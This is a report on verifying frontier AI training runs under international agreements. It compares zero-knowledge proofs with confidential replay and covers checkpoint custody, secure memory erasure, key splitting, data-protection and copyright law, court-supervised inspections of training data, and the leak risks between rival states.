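Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by having the developer prove how well the finished model predicts text, instead of how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights before the inspector chooses the text. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens of text, Liang and colleagues estimate 131 seconds of proving time for the operations their prototype covers. The computation needed doesn't grow with the length of the training run. However, the inspector learns almost nothing about how the developer trained the model, so the proof couldn't be used to enforce a limit on training compute.

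### A proposal for frontier training runs

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed proving randomly chosen parts of a run. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the model's architecture, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results per layer at every step, while network taps hash the traffic between servers.
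3. After the record is fixed, the inspector draws a random challenge.
4. The developer re-runs the chosen step on its own machines and feeds the intermediate results into a proving program.
5. The program proves that these results match the hashes and that a random sample of the calculations is correct.

The proving program doesn't have to repeat the training, because the developer's own replay supplies the numbers. It would also reproduce the GPUs' rounding exactly and keep the architecture secret.

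Checking only a random sample of the calculations in a step takes less computation but makes the proof weaker. If the program checks 500 calculations and 1 percent of all the calculations are false, it has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one false calculation. If only one in a billion is false, that chance falls to about 1 in 2 million. An ordinary replay repeats every calculation in the segment, though it may miss a change smaller than its tolerance.

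Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029, and would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run. Most of the added cost comes from making the training exactly repeatable, which slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2 percent. They have not measured the cost at frontier scale.

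These percentages cover only the additional work during training, not the work of making the proofs, so they aren't comparable with FlashProve's 70 to 95 times or the 500,000-fold overhead that Baker and colleagues reported for proofs of training.

The 36-month estimate also assumes a fairly simple target. The design does not yet cover models divided into experts, reinforcement learning, training across several data centers or traffic inside a server. It would not cover the model in the worked example, which uses only a tenth of its parameters at a time. Thirteen research and engineering problems remain open, including how to match the numbers inside the model to the traffic that the taps capture. AI could speed up some of this work, since Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve. But 36 months still looks optimistic for a system that two rival states would accept.

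Requiring exact repeatability would also make the check less forgiving. If a cosmic ray flipped one bit during the original run, a replay might still pass within its tolerance. But the developer could not produce a cryptographic proof of the affected calculation, and would need another way to show that the cause was innocent.

### Proof or confidential replay

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Confidential replay |
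|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The files stay with the developer; the inspector gets the statement and a proof | The files enter a guarded cluster; the inspector gets a verdict |
| Computing needed to check a segment | Perhaps 1,000 times the original, judging by LoRA | About the same as the original for each cluster that repeats it, plus the cost of guarding the room |
| Maturity | One LoRA step on a model with 13 billion parameters | Ordinary AI chips can do the calculation, but nobody has tested the complete secure arrangement |
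| What both sides must trust | The mathematics, the proof software and any network taps | The guards, the room and at least one machine per side |
| Secret tests | The developer learns what the test is | The cluster can hide the test from the developer |

Proofs appeal to rival states mainly because neither has to trust the other's chips. An inspector can write its own checking program from a public specification and run it on its own computers. Confidential replay lacks this advantage, but it can check the training developers do today, with their existing code.

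Because of this difference in maturity, Cankaya makes an isolated evaluation room the "tentative plan A" and zero-knowledge proofs plan B, to be adopted "if and when they mature and become a better choice". Cankaya's system is meant for the near term, and *AViD Workshop 2026* still listed assurance of training as a direction for future research.

Negotiators who choose the room first could still switch to proofs later. Cankaya separates collecting evidence from evaluating it, and both plans check random samples of records that the developer has already committed to. Negotiators could prepare for a switch by choosing a hash function that takes far less computation inside a proof than others do. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use one such function, Poseidon, for the intermediate results. If the developer used it from the start and kept the underlying files, a later proof system could check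 old records as well as new ones.

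## What happens to the copies after a replay?

Unlike a cryptographic proof, a replay puts copies of the developer's files on other machines. After the verdict, the two sides have to destroy those copies and show that they have done so. They also have to decide how long the developer must keep the originals, which inspectors may want to examine again years later.

### Following one checkpoint through the replay

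Suppose the inspector picks steps 250,000 to 250,100 of the worked example. The replay needs the checkpoints at both ends, which take up 28 TB, and 24 GB of training data. In Cankaya's arrangement of three clusters, the files would go through these stages:

| Stage | Where the files are | Who could copy them |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The developer's drives | The developer's staff; anyone who breaks into its network |
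| Selection | Still on those drives, while the inspector has only hashes | Nobody new |
| Loading | A loading machine and the cables into the replay room | The operators; anyone with a hidden connection |
| Replay | The memory of all three clusters | Whoever rigged one of the machines; a guard or technician in the room |
| After the verdict | Any memory or drive the clusters used | A technician who replaces a failed part before the wipe |
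| Destruction | Nowhere, if the wipe works | Whoever takes old drives away for disposal |

Each cluster receives its own copy, so 28 TB of checkpoints becomes 84 TB. Each cluster also computes its own version of the final checkpoint. Rounding usually makes this version slightly different from the developer's file, which changes its hash. A guard who searched the machines for files matching the developer's hashes would therefore miss it, even though a thief could use it just as well as the original.

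### Who keeps the originals

The inspector's hashes reveal any later change to a file, whoever stores it. The main custody arrangements differ in how well they protect against other dangers:

| Arrangement | If a fire destroys the developer's copy | If the developer refuses to cooperate | If a state seizes the storage site |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps everything; the inspector holds only hashes | The record is gone | The inspector has no files to check | A foreign state cannot reach the files, but the developer's own government can |
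| A neutral site holds an encrypted copy; the developer holds the key | The copy survives | The copy is useless without the key | The state gets unreadable data |
| A third party holds both copy and key in escrow, and releases them on agreed conditions | The copy survives | The third party can release it | The state may get everything |
| A neutral site holds an encrypted copy; several parties hold parts of the key | The copy survives | Enough of the others can open it | The state gets unreadable data unless it also controls enough key holders |

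Cankaya chooses the first arrangement and does not let even encrypted files leave the developer's site. Both sides store the hashes, so neither can later substitute a different list. In the worked example, one hash for each checkpoint and each batch would take up only about 16 megabytes. A missing file counts as a failed check, so a developer cannot hide cheating by "losing" the evidence. An honest developer whose drives fail would also fail the check, so the developer needs a second copy of the files in another of its own buildings.

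An encrypted copy stored elsewhere would survive a fire, but a thief could copy it and wait for someone to leak the key. Stolen weights would lose value in the meantime. If the cost of training an equally good model falls fourfold each year, as the estimate quoted earlier suggests, it would fall to about a thousandth of its original level after five years. But medical records in the training data would still be sensitive. Baker and colleagues suggest that large data owners could keep their own data and submit it when asked, so a hospital could store its records and send only the chosen batches to the replay room.

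The inspector also needs to know that an encrypted deposit contains the right file. A developer could deposit encrypted random numbers instead, and nobody would notice until the inspector needed the record. To prevent this, the replay room could decrypt a few randomly chosen deposits and compare their hashes with the inspector's list.

### Splitting the key

An encryption key is a large number. To divide it so that any three of five holders can recover it, the developer picks a random curve

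f(x) = s + ax + bx²

where s is the key, and gives the holders the values f(1) to f(5). If s = 7, a = 2 and b = 1, they receive 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three of these values determine the curve, and therefore s. Two values are not enough, because a curve of this type can pass through them for any choice of s. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which the size of the values gives no clues.)

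This method reassembles the key in one place, where someone could copy it. Threshold encryption instead lets the holders decrypt a file jointly. Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) define it so that any t of k parties can decrypt the file, while any smaller group learns nothing about its content.

If every holder must take part, one lost part of the key can prevent decryption. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void an election because one of its three trustees lost his part of the key to the results and all three parts were required, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reports that the association then decided to require only two of the three.

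If each holder independently has a 5 percent chance of losing their part, requiring all three parts to read the files creates a 14 percent chance that the files become unreadable. Requiring two of three lowers the risk to 0.7 percent, and requiring three of five lowers it to 0.1 percent. A thief with a 5 percent chance of stealing each part would also have a 0.1 percent chance of getting three of the five. These figures assume that the holders are independent, which would not be true if three of them answered to the same government.

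The choice of holders is also a political question. If the developer's side holds two parts, the inspector's side holds two and a neutral body holds one, the inspector's side can open the files with only the neutral body's help. The developer could insist that one of its own holders always take part, but that would let it block any inspection by refusing.

### Deleting keys and filling memory

Deleting the key is the quickest way to destroy an encrypted copy, however large. This doesn't affect unencrypted copies, including the readable files a replay has to work on, or copies encrypted with another key. Someone may also have copied the key before it was deleted. If the key is split among five holders and any three can reconstruct it, at least three must destroy their parts, and the developer has to trust that they did.

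The clusters' memory needs a different test, called a proof of secure erasure. If a machine can hold exactly 1.5 TB, and its operator can prove that it is holding 1.5 TB of fresh random data, then it has no room for anything else. Researchers developed this test to remove malicious software from cheap devices such as sensors.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) tested seven versions of these protocols on three small devices, the largest with 440 kilobytes of memory. In the earliest method, from 2010, a verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, and the device returns a calculation that uses all of it. In a 2011 method, the verifier sends only a short number from which the device generates the data itself, but the work grows with the square of the memory size. A faster method from 2014 can prove the erasure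 of only a thirty-second of the memory. The study found that the slower devices could take several seconds and that no method was best in every setting.

The early methods require the device to be cut off from outside help, because a cheater could otherwise have another computer store the random data and answer the questions. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes timing each answer, with a limit too short for a distant computer to meet.

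Amodo adapted this approach to AI servers, in work that samdorey describes in *Memory Wipes*. The machine fills its memory with values that depend on one another:

L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))

Here L(n) is the value stored at location n, H is a hash function, p₁ to pₖ are other locations whose values the machine calculated earlier, and ‖ joins values end to end. The checking party then asks for the values at random locations and allows one millisecond for each answer. In Amodo's test, the server's main processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes in that time, while rebuilding a missing value would take at least 65,536. A correct answer within the millisecond therefore shows that the machine had stored the value.

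Amodo estimated from tests on a server with H200 chips that wiping one tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, excluding its drives. Including the drives could extend this to more than 24 hours, because a tray has about 15 TB of storage and a 1 TB test drive took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill, slowing sharply after the first 12 GB. Cankaya gives similar estimates of tens of minutes for working memory and hours for built-in drives. The method is still at an early stage, and Amodo had to correct its first published times because the calculation had left out part of a security requirement.

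Amodo designed the wipe so that inspectors could check that a developer's machine isn't hiding anything. After a replay, the developer would instead be checking the inspector's cluster. Each side has a reason to want the wipe, because erasing a device protects its previous owner's secrets and assures the next owner that it contains no malicious software (*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, 2019).

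All the machines must be full of random data at the same time, or a cheat could move the files between them during the wipe. Repeating a 43-minute wipe after each of 29 segments would add about 21 hours to a three-day inspection. The parties could save most of that time by wiping once at the end, if the guards stayed and the cables remained disconnected until then.

### What a wipe can miss

It is much harder to verify that small secrets have been removed than large ones. A thief who kept 1 percent of a machine's memory would face a 95 percent chance of detection after about 300 random questions. For one megabyte of training code on a machine with 1.5 TB of memory, reaching the same chance would take about 4.5 million questions, or 75 minutes at a millisecond each.

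Some memory must also hold the wiping program. Amodo expects to reduce this memory to less than 1 GiB (about a billion bytes). That is far too little to hold the example model's weights, but enough for all its training code and settings. Turning off the power clears ordinary working memory, but not the small flash chips that store a machine's built-in software.

Flash drives have a similar problem, because they contain spare storage that the computer can't directly address. Cankaya lists this spare storage as an open question. Bursuc and colleagues say that a proof of secure erasure is not a tool for making data unrecoverable by advanced forensic techniques. A state laboratory might therefore recover traces from a drive that had passed the test.

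*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, defines erasure as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort". Cyber Compliance Watch summarizes NIST's three levels as overwriting the storage a user can reach, using stronger methods meant to prevent recovery in a laboratory, and physically destroying the device. When the thief may be a rival state, physical destruction is the safest choice for anything that keeps data without power.

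Destroying the drives would be cheap. Baker and colleagues use a 2024 price of $90 for a 2 TB drive, so enough drives for all three clusters' copies would cost about $3,800. Destroying the AI chips after every inspection would cost far more. Shavit's requirement that the cluster have no lasting storage avoids much of this problem. The parties could remove the drives from the AI servers, shred any used for loading, wipe the memory and then cut the power. They could also keep the machines locked in the room between inspections, so that anyone trying to take out leftover data would still have to get past the guards.

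Shredding a machine would also destroy evidence. If the developer later suspected that the inspector's cluster had secretly stored its files, neither side could examine the parts. The developer could demand an examination before the machine is shredded, but the inspector might worry about revealing its own security methods.

Even a perfect wipe proves only that one machine is empty. Copying a file doesn't change the original, and no test of a machine can show whether someone copied its contents earlier. The developer therefore has to rely on the guards, the shielding and the limits on output as long as readable copies exist. Inspectors face the same problem if an agreement requires a developer to delete a forbidden model, because the developer can wipe every machine it shows them and keep a copy somewhere else.

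### How long to keep the record

Inspectors want to keep old records so they can re-check them with better tests, but developers want them deleted, because every extra month gives thieves more time to steal them. Shavit proposes that developers keep the training transcript until the inspector has checked it. Baker and colleagues mention storing sensitive data for perhaps days, especially when the checks find no discrepancies.

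A schedule can treat parts of the record differently, because they vary greatly in size and in how useful they are to a later inspector. To reduce storage, Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector pick a random sample from the hashes, without seeing the data, and that the developer keep only the files in that sample. For training, the inspector could do this each month, after the developer has committed to that month's record. The inspector could choose 29 segments to replay now and 29 to hold in reserve, in case a failure or a new test requires more replays.

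The costs below assume that the drives last only one year, which is how Baker and colleagues calculate the cost of storage.

| Record | How long the developer keeps it | Size | Storage cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes, verdicts and job logs (the inspector keeps a copy too) | As long as the agreement lasts | Megabytes | Almost nothing |
| A checkpoint for every 100 steps | Up to one month, until the inspector chooses its segments | 70,000 TB | $262,500 |
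| Both checkpoints for each of 58 segments | One year | 1,624 TB | $73,000 |
| Ordered data, code and settings | Five years | 120 TB | $27,000 |

Storage would cost about $363,000 in total. That would add about 1.5 percent to the cost of the run, which is $25 million for 12.5 million chip-hours at the $2 per chip-hour that Baker and colleagues assume. Servers, electricity and guards would cost extra, and backing up the last two items would add another $100,000.

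This is much more than the 0.01 percent that Baker and colleagues estimate for storing the text that customers send to a finished model. Checkpoints account for most of the difference. If the developer kept every checkpoint for five years, storage would cost nearly $16 million, or 63 percent of the training run's cost.

After the first year, no checkpoints would be left for further replays. If the training was exactly repeatable, the developer could recreate a checkpoint by training again from the start, and the inspector could compare its hash with the old one. This could cost as much as the original run, so it would make sense only if the inspector had a serious suspicion.

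The agreement would also need exceptions to these deadlines. An unresolved failure should delay the deletion of the files involved, but only for a fixed period. Otherwise, an inspector could keep a developer's checkpoints in storage indefinitely by never closing the case. Privacy law might also require the developer to delete some training data before the five years end. The inspector could keep the hashes of the deleted data, but could no longer test what it contained.

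## May a developer lawfully hand over its training data?

The law may forbid a developer to keep parts of its training record or to copy them into a replay room, which would make a schedule for keeping the record of little use. This problem can arise with three kinds of training data: personal data, copyrighted works, and data the developer holds under a contract. These often overlap; a single customer email, for example, can be all three.

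No court has ruled on a replay. Existing rules suggest that a developer could often run one at its own site, but would need clearer legal authority to send the data abroad or to keep data that someone has a right to have deleted.

### Does a sealed replay count as disclosure?

If the cluster is in the developer's building and only the verdict leaves the building, the inspector learns almost nothing about any person or book in the training data, so the developer can fairly argue that it has disclosed nothing. But the law also regulates what the developer itself does with the files.

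The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any "processing" of personal data, which includes storing and copying it even if nobody looks at it. Copyright law lets the owner of a work control copying. A US appeals court held in 1993 that loading a program into a computer's memory makes a copy, while another held in 2008 that data kept in a buffer for about a second did not last long enough to count as a copy. A replay holds its batches for hours, so it probably makes copies, though they may be lawful.

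| Data | Is a sealed replay disclosure? | Is it copying? | Is it a transfer abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Probably not, if the inspector gets only a verdict | Yes, and the copying needs a legal basis | Yes, if the developer sends the files to someone abroad or lets them open the files from there |
| Copyrighted works | Rarely matters, since nobody shows the works to the public | Probably, so the developer needs permission or an exception such as fair use | Each country's copyright law governs the copies on its territory |
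| Licensed data | Depends on how the contract defines it | The contract may allow copies only for named purposes or on named machines | The contract may name the permitted countries |

Cankaya's three-cluster arrangement is legally riskier because the inspector owns one of the clusters, and that cluster holds readable copies of the training data. A court might decide that the developer disclosed the data by loading it onto that cluster, even if the guards let nothing out.

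Contracts are the easiest of the three obstacles to remove in advance. Many allow disclosures that the law requires, and a developer could write into every new license a clause permitting inspections. Old licenses would remain a problem, especially any that let the supplier demand deletion of the data when the license ends.

### Personal data in the EU

The GDPR requires a legal basis for each use of personal data. A legal obligation can be a basis, but only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member state, so a demand from an American or Chinese inspector would not be enough. Another possible basis is legitimate interest, which requires the developer to weigh its reasons against the rights of the people in the data.

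Developers often rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis for training on personal data, although lawyers dispute whether they may. On October 21, 2026, EU member states agreed on a proposal to change data protection law (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). A new article would expressly let companies use personal data on this basis to develop and operate AI (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament does not expect to settle its position until February 2027. Even if it passes, the article may not cover a check by an outside government, which is not obviously part of developing or operating a model.

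To send personal data to a cluster outside the European Economic Area, the developer generally also needs either a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately or safeguards such as standard contract clauses. It needs neither if it transfers the data for important reasons of public interest that EU or national law recognizes. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement with the EU or a member state. A treaty on AI inspections could be that agreement.

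Whether an inspector receives personal data depends on whether they can reasonably identify people from it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that data stripped of names can be personal for a company that can restore them but not for a recipient with no reasonable way to do so. An inspector who sees only "pass" has an even stronger argument that they receive no personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that EU governments want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add standards for removing identities.

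### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

The EU already has a legal power to inspect frontier models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, an online copy of part of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request access to weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including more access than the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running.

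Training data and old checkpoints aren't on the list. The list is open-ended, so the Commission could argue that it covers both. But the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the power concerns access to a model, so a developer would have reasonable grounds to challenge an order to re-run its training.

The Commission may require a developer to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do, which would conflict with the precautions in a replay room. Switching it off stops the developer from learning how the Commission tests models, but without those logs the developer would find it hard to show that an evaluator had copied a file.

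Outside experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols, and the Commission considers their ties to AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Article 78 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, allows authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary and requires them to delete it once they no longer need it. The Act leaves data protection law in force, as shown in the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An order under the Act would therefore not excuse a developer from the GDPR's other duties.

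### Sending data out of China and the United States

China restricts both the export of data and its disclosure to foreign authorities. Under Article 36 of its Data Security Law, nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without government approval, and its personal information law has a similar rule. Export rules from March 2024 require a government security assessment for exports of "important data" and for exports of personal data on more than a million people in a calendar year. Large training datasets could easily include data on that many people.

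Chinese regulators also treat data as exported if it stays in China but someone abroad can search or download it. A sealed cluster inside China that released only a verdict would give foreigners no such access. The developer would still be wise to ask for approval, because the law doesn't define how much information an inspector must receive for the data to count as "provided". In practice, the Chinese government would decide whether any replay went ahead, and it could refuse one inspection while allowing others.

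US law focuses more on the weights and methods. A trade secret keeps its legal protection only if the company takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Showing it to an inspector under a duty of confidentiality doesn't normally end that protection, but the duty is of little use if the company can't enforce it against a foreign government.

Export controls can apply even if nothing leaves the country. Under US rules, letting a foreign national in the United States see controlled technology or source code counts as an export to that person's country. A foreign inspector who reads code could therefore trigger the rules, while one who sees only a verdict probably would not. A rule issued in January 2025 would have controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce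 it. The worked example, at about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, would have been below that limit. Other controls can still apply to code for restricted technologies or to exports to military users.

American export rules also include a license exception for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors receive equipment and technology that the rules would otherwise restrict. A treaty on AI could prompt a similar exception for replays.

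### How plaintiffs inspected OpenAI's training data

Courts have more experience than treaty inspectors with giving an opposing party access to training data. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for training on their articles, and their lawyers needed to search the data. *Stipulation and Order Re* (2024), from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, approved an arrangement in which OpenAI kept the data and the plaintiffs searched it where it was held.

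OpenAI provided a secured laptop in a locked room at its San Francisco offices or another place of its choosing. The laptop could reach the computer that stored the data but no unauthorized machine. The main rules were:

- Visitors gave five days' notice, showed identification, signed a log and accepted a confidentiality agreement.
- They could not bring in phones, cameras, computers or drives.
- They could take notes on a separate computer, but not copy training data into them or write them in code. File names and statistics, such as the number of matches, were allowed.
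- At the end of the day, they could copy their notes onto a drive while OpenAI supervised.
- OpenAI could watch from outside the room, but only to prevent recording, copying or transmission.
- The plaintiffs could request limited excerpts for court papers. OpenAI had seven business days to supply them or object, and the court could settle a dispute.
- They could ask for their own search software on the laptop, subject to OpenAI's approval.

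The court also approved nearly identical rules on notes and devices for Microsoft's data in the *Stipulated order re training data inspection protocol* (2025). Authors suing Anthropic negotiated similar terms in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025).

The publishers say the arrangement worked badly. Their *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions* (2026) describes nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. The publishers say that OpenAI refused to install some of their software and stopped searches in progress, and that its engineers later erased the publishers' programs and search results from one machine. They also allege that OpenAI had tools that could have run the searches all along. These are one side's allegations in a request for penalties, but they show how much an inspector depends on whoever runs the computer.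 Giving the inspector a separate cluster in a replay room would reduce that dependence.

In January 2025, another court went further and ordered OpenAI to give a complete GPT-4 training dataset to lawyers for a group of authors, as Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports. OpenAI had offered only documents of at least 20,000 words, and argued that the full dataset would end up on a less secure system. The judge required a security plan, which the parties filed under seal. In a case against Meta, however, a judge found that producing the raw data would be too burdensome because of its size.

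These cases are good evidence that trade secrecy doesn't entitle a developer to refuse all inspection under US law. They are weaker evidence about treaties, because the judge could punish either side and the people given access were lawyers and experts who had signed enforceable promises.

The publishers' attempt to study ChatGPT conversations also showed a limit of anonymization. For one test, the parties in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* agreed to draw two samples of 5 million rows each, which OpenAI would try to anonymize before searching them for keywords. The publishers received only the number of matches, MLex reports, which is close to receiving only a verdict. But when OpenAI later produced 20 million conversations, it had removed so much that the judge called them "unusable". Anonymization is an even bigger problem for a replay, because changing a name in the training text changes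 the tokens, and with them the hash and the gradient.

### When the law orders a deletion

A replay needs the exact data that the developer trained on, but people can sometimes require the developer to erase some of it. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a person can demand the erasure of their personal data if, for example, they withdraw consent or the developer never had a right to the data. The developer must act without undue delay and normally reply within a month.

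Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and to destroy the downloaded files. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) gave it 30 days from final judgment to destroy the files and all copies that came from them, and required it to certify in writing that it had done so. Anthropic could keep copies it had made by scanning books. The court approved the settlement in 2026, and the Authors Guild's *Court grants final approval Anthropic copyright settlement* lists the destruction of the files among the benefits to authors.

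Anthropic stated that none of the pirated files were in the training data of its commercial models. If so, destroying them would not prevent a replay of those models' training, though it could affect replays of experimental models. The settlement covers only conduct up to August 25, 2025, and gives Anthropic no license to copy the books later. If a developer in that position kept such files and loaded them into a replay room, the copyright owners could sue over the new copies.

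OpenAI has already deleted two datasets of this kind, Books1 and Books2. Authors suing the company point out in *In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) that these are the only training datasets OpenAI says it has ever deleted. They made up 16 percent of GPT-3's training mix, according to OpenAI's 2020 paper on the model. An exact replay of GPT-3's training would need copies of both, and almost every batch would include text from them.

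OpenAI's reason for deleting the pirated books is still secret. A magistrate judge ruled that the company had to reveal its lawyers' discussions of the deletion, but a district judge reversed this in February 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI discussions about deleting pirated books deemed privileged by US judge* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again* (2025) notes that deleting data after training would fit the ruling in the Anthropic case, where the judge objected to the company's permanent library of pirated books. A developer could therefore add to its liability by keeping everything for future inspectors, but it risks punishment for destroying evidence if it deletes files after a lawsuit begins.

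Courts have dealt with a similar conflict by making companies set data aside. In May 2025, the judge in the Times case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI said in *Response to NYT data demands* that it would store them separately and that only a small legal and security team could access them. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York ended this continuing duty that October in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). The law firm Duane Morris concludes in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that a conflict with privacy law does not by itself excuse a company for deleting evidence.

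### Replaying an incomplete record

A few deletions can block a surprising number of replays. The worked example has 5,000 segments of 100 steps. If each deletion removes one sequence from a random place in the run, the share of segments that lose something after d deletions is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)ᵈ

After 1,000 deletions, 18 percent of the segments are no longer intact, and after 5,000, 63 percent are. Deleting a whole source is worse, because even a source that supplied 0.1 percent of the data would appear about 15 times in every batch, so deleting it would leave practically no segment intact.

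The simplest remedy is for the inspector to choose segments each month and replay them promptly, so that many checks finish before a deletion falls due. Early replay would not help with old records, though, and a developer couldn't lawfully postpone every deletion for the inspector's convenience.

Developers could also record what they delete. A developer could hash each training example with a different secret random number, then hash the list of those hashes. It could later delete one example, keep its hash, and still prove that the rest of the batch is unchanged. A log would give the date and legal reason for each deletion. But a dishonest developer could delete code for cyberattacks and log it as a customer's private email. A data protection authority could confirm that the deletion request was real, but it would also have to examine the example before the developer destroyed it. Otherwise,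 the developer could attach a genuine request to the wrong example.

If the inspector picks another segment whenever data is missing, a cheating developer can delete one document from every forged segment and avoid having any of them checked. The agreement could set a limit, such as two blocked segments in a sample of 29. However, a developer who had forged and blocked a tenth of the run would stay within that limit 43 percent of the time, and an honest developer with 1,000 scattered deletions would exceed it 92 percent of the time. A fixed limit is therefore a poor test on its own, and the inspector would need to investigate why data is missing.

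Inspectors could instead replay the training without the missing items and accept a slightly larger error. One missing sequence out of nearly 15,000 in a batch should have little effect, though researchers would need to measure it. The share of data allowed to be missing has to stay tiny, because 0.1 percent of the example's data is 30 billion tokens, which is more than enough for a forbidden dataset. Systems that require an exact match couldn't use this remedy. Saving the missing sequence's gradient would restore the match, but it would take up about 2 TB, and Li and Li's work suggests that someone might rebuild the deleted text from it.

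A treaty exemption would keep the record complete. The GDPR already allows a developer to refuse erasure when EU or national law requires it to keep the data, so legislators could create a duty to preserve training data until the inspection ends. US law offers a partial precedent for copyright. If a company infringes while acting for the government and with its consent, the copyright owner can claim compensation only from the government. A developer could abuse an exemption by keeping pirated books on the pretext of inspection and training on them again. Encrypting the data and giving an outside body part of the key would make that harder, but people who wanted their data erased would still have to wait.

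### Limits on using what inspectors find

Developers may fear what an inspection could find almost as much as they fear a leak. An inspector who traces randomly chosen documents to their sources could find a pirated library, customers' files that the developer had promised not to use, or signs that it had trained on a rival's model. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company willfully infringes. In its settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

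OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* defends training on copyrighted works as fair use. Even a developer confident in that defense has reason to avoid creating new evidence for plaintiffs, who could ask a court for an inspector's report or question the engineers who attended the inspection.

An agreement could allow findings to be used only for the treaty's purposes. The court protocols come close to this by restricting training data to approved people and controlling which excerpts they can take. *Stipulated order regarding protective order in NYT and newspapers cases* (2025) also limits who may disclose protected material. US census law goes further by making companies' own copies of their census reports immune from legal process and allowing officials to use the answers only for statistics. Similar immunity for replay records would encourage developers to cooperate.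 Authors could still sue using evidence from elsewhere, as they do now.

The EU's rules for evaluating models give developers less protection. If the Commission opens a case that could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers and experts may use documents from the file only for that case or related ones under the AI Act. The Commission may disclose information it needs to prove an infringement. It may also release confidential information if it finds an overriding interest, but it must first give the owner at least a week to object. It normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts that period, usually up to a maximum of ten years.

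A complete ban on other uses would prevent an inspector from reporting evidence of serious crimes they might find, such as stolen medical records or signs that a developer was helping someone plan an attack. The agreement could let a joint panel release findings about a short list of serious crimes that excludes copyright disputes. The inspector's government would have an incentive to stretch this list, so the developer's side would want a vote on each release.

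These limits are hard to enforce against a rival state, which could pass a tip to its own companies or to a plaintiff without revealing its source. Restricting the tests is more reliable. If the cluster checks only for cyberattack code and reports "pass" or "fail", it produces no list of pirated books that anyone could misuse.

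## Who loses most if an inspection leaks?

A stolen model is worth most to a thief who couldn't have built it. If two rival states inspect each other and both inspections leak, the state that is ahead loses more, because it gets a model it hardly needs while its rival gets a better one than the rival's own companies have made. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that a leading state may refuse to cooperate on AI safety if doing so would help a rival catch up.

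But weights are only one of the secrets in a replay, and the balance is different for the others:

| Secret | What a leader loses | What a laggard loses |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The months a rival would need to catch up | Little, though the leader's government could study them for weaknesses |
| Methods | An advantage that carries over to later models | Ways to get more out of fewer chips, which the leader can use too |
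| Training data | Costly expert-written examples; customers' files | The same, plus possible evidence that it trained on a rival's model |
| Type and origin of its chips | Usually little | Possible evidence that it got around export controls |

### How large the gap is

The best public estimates compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so these estimates also give a rough idea of how far Chinese developers trail American ones.

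*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on an index of benchmark tests. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so both sides of an inspection agreement would have developers that trail the leading closed models.

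Other estimates are mostly larger. They come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from Britain's AI Security Institute in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and from a comparison across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*

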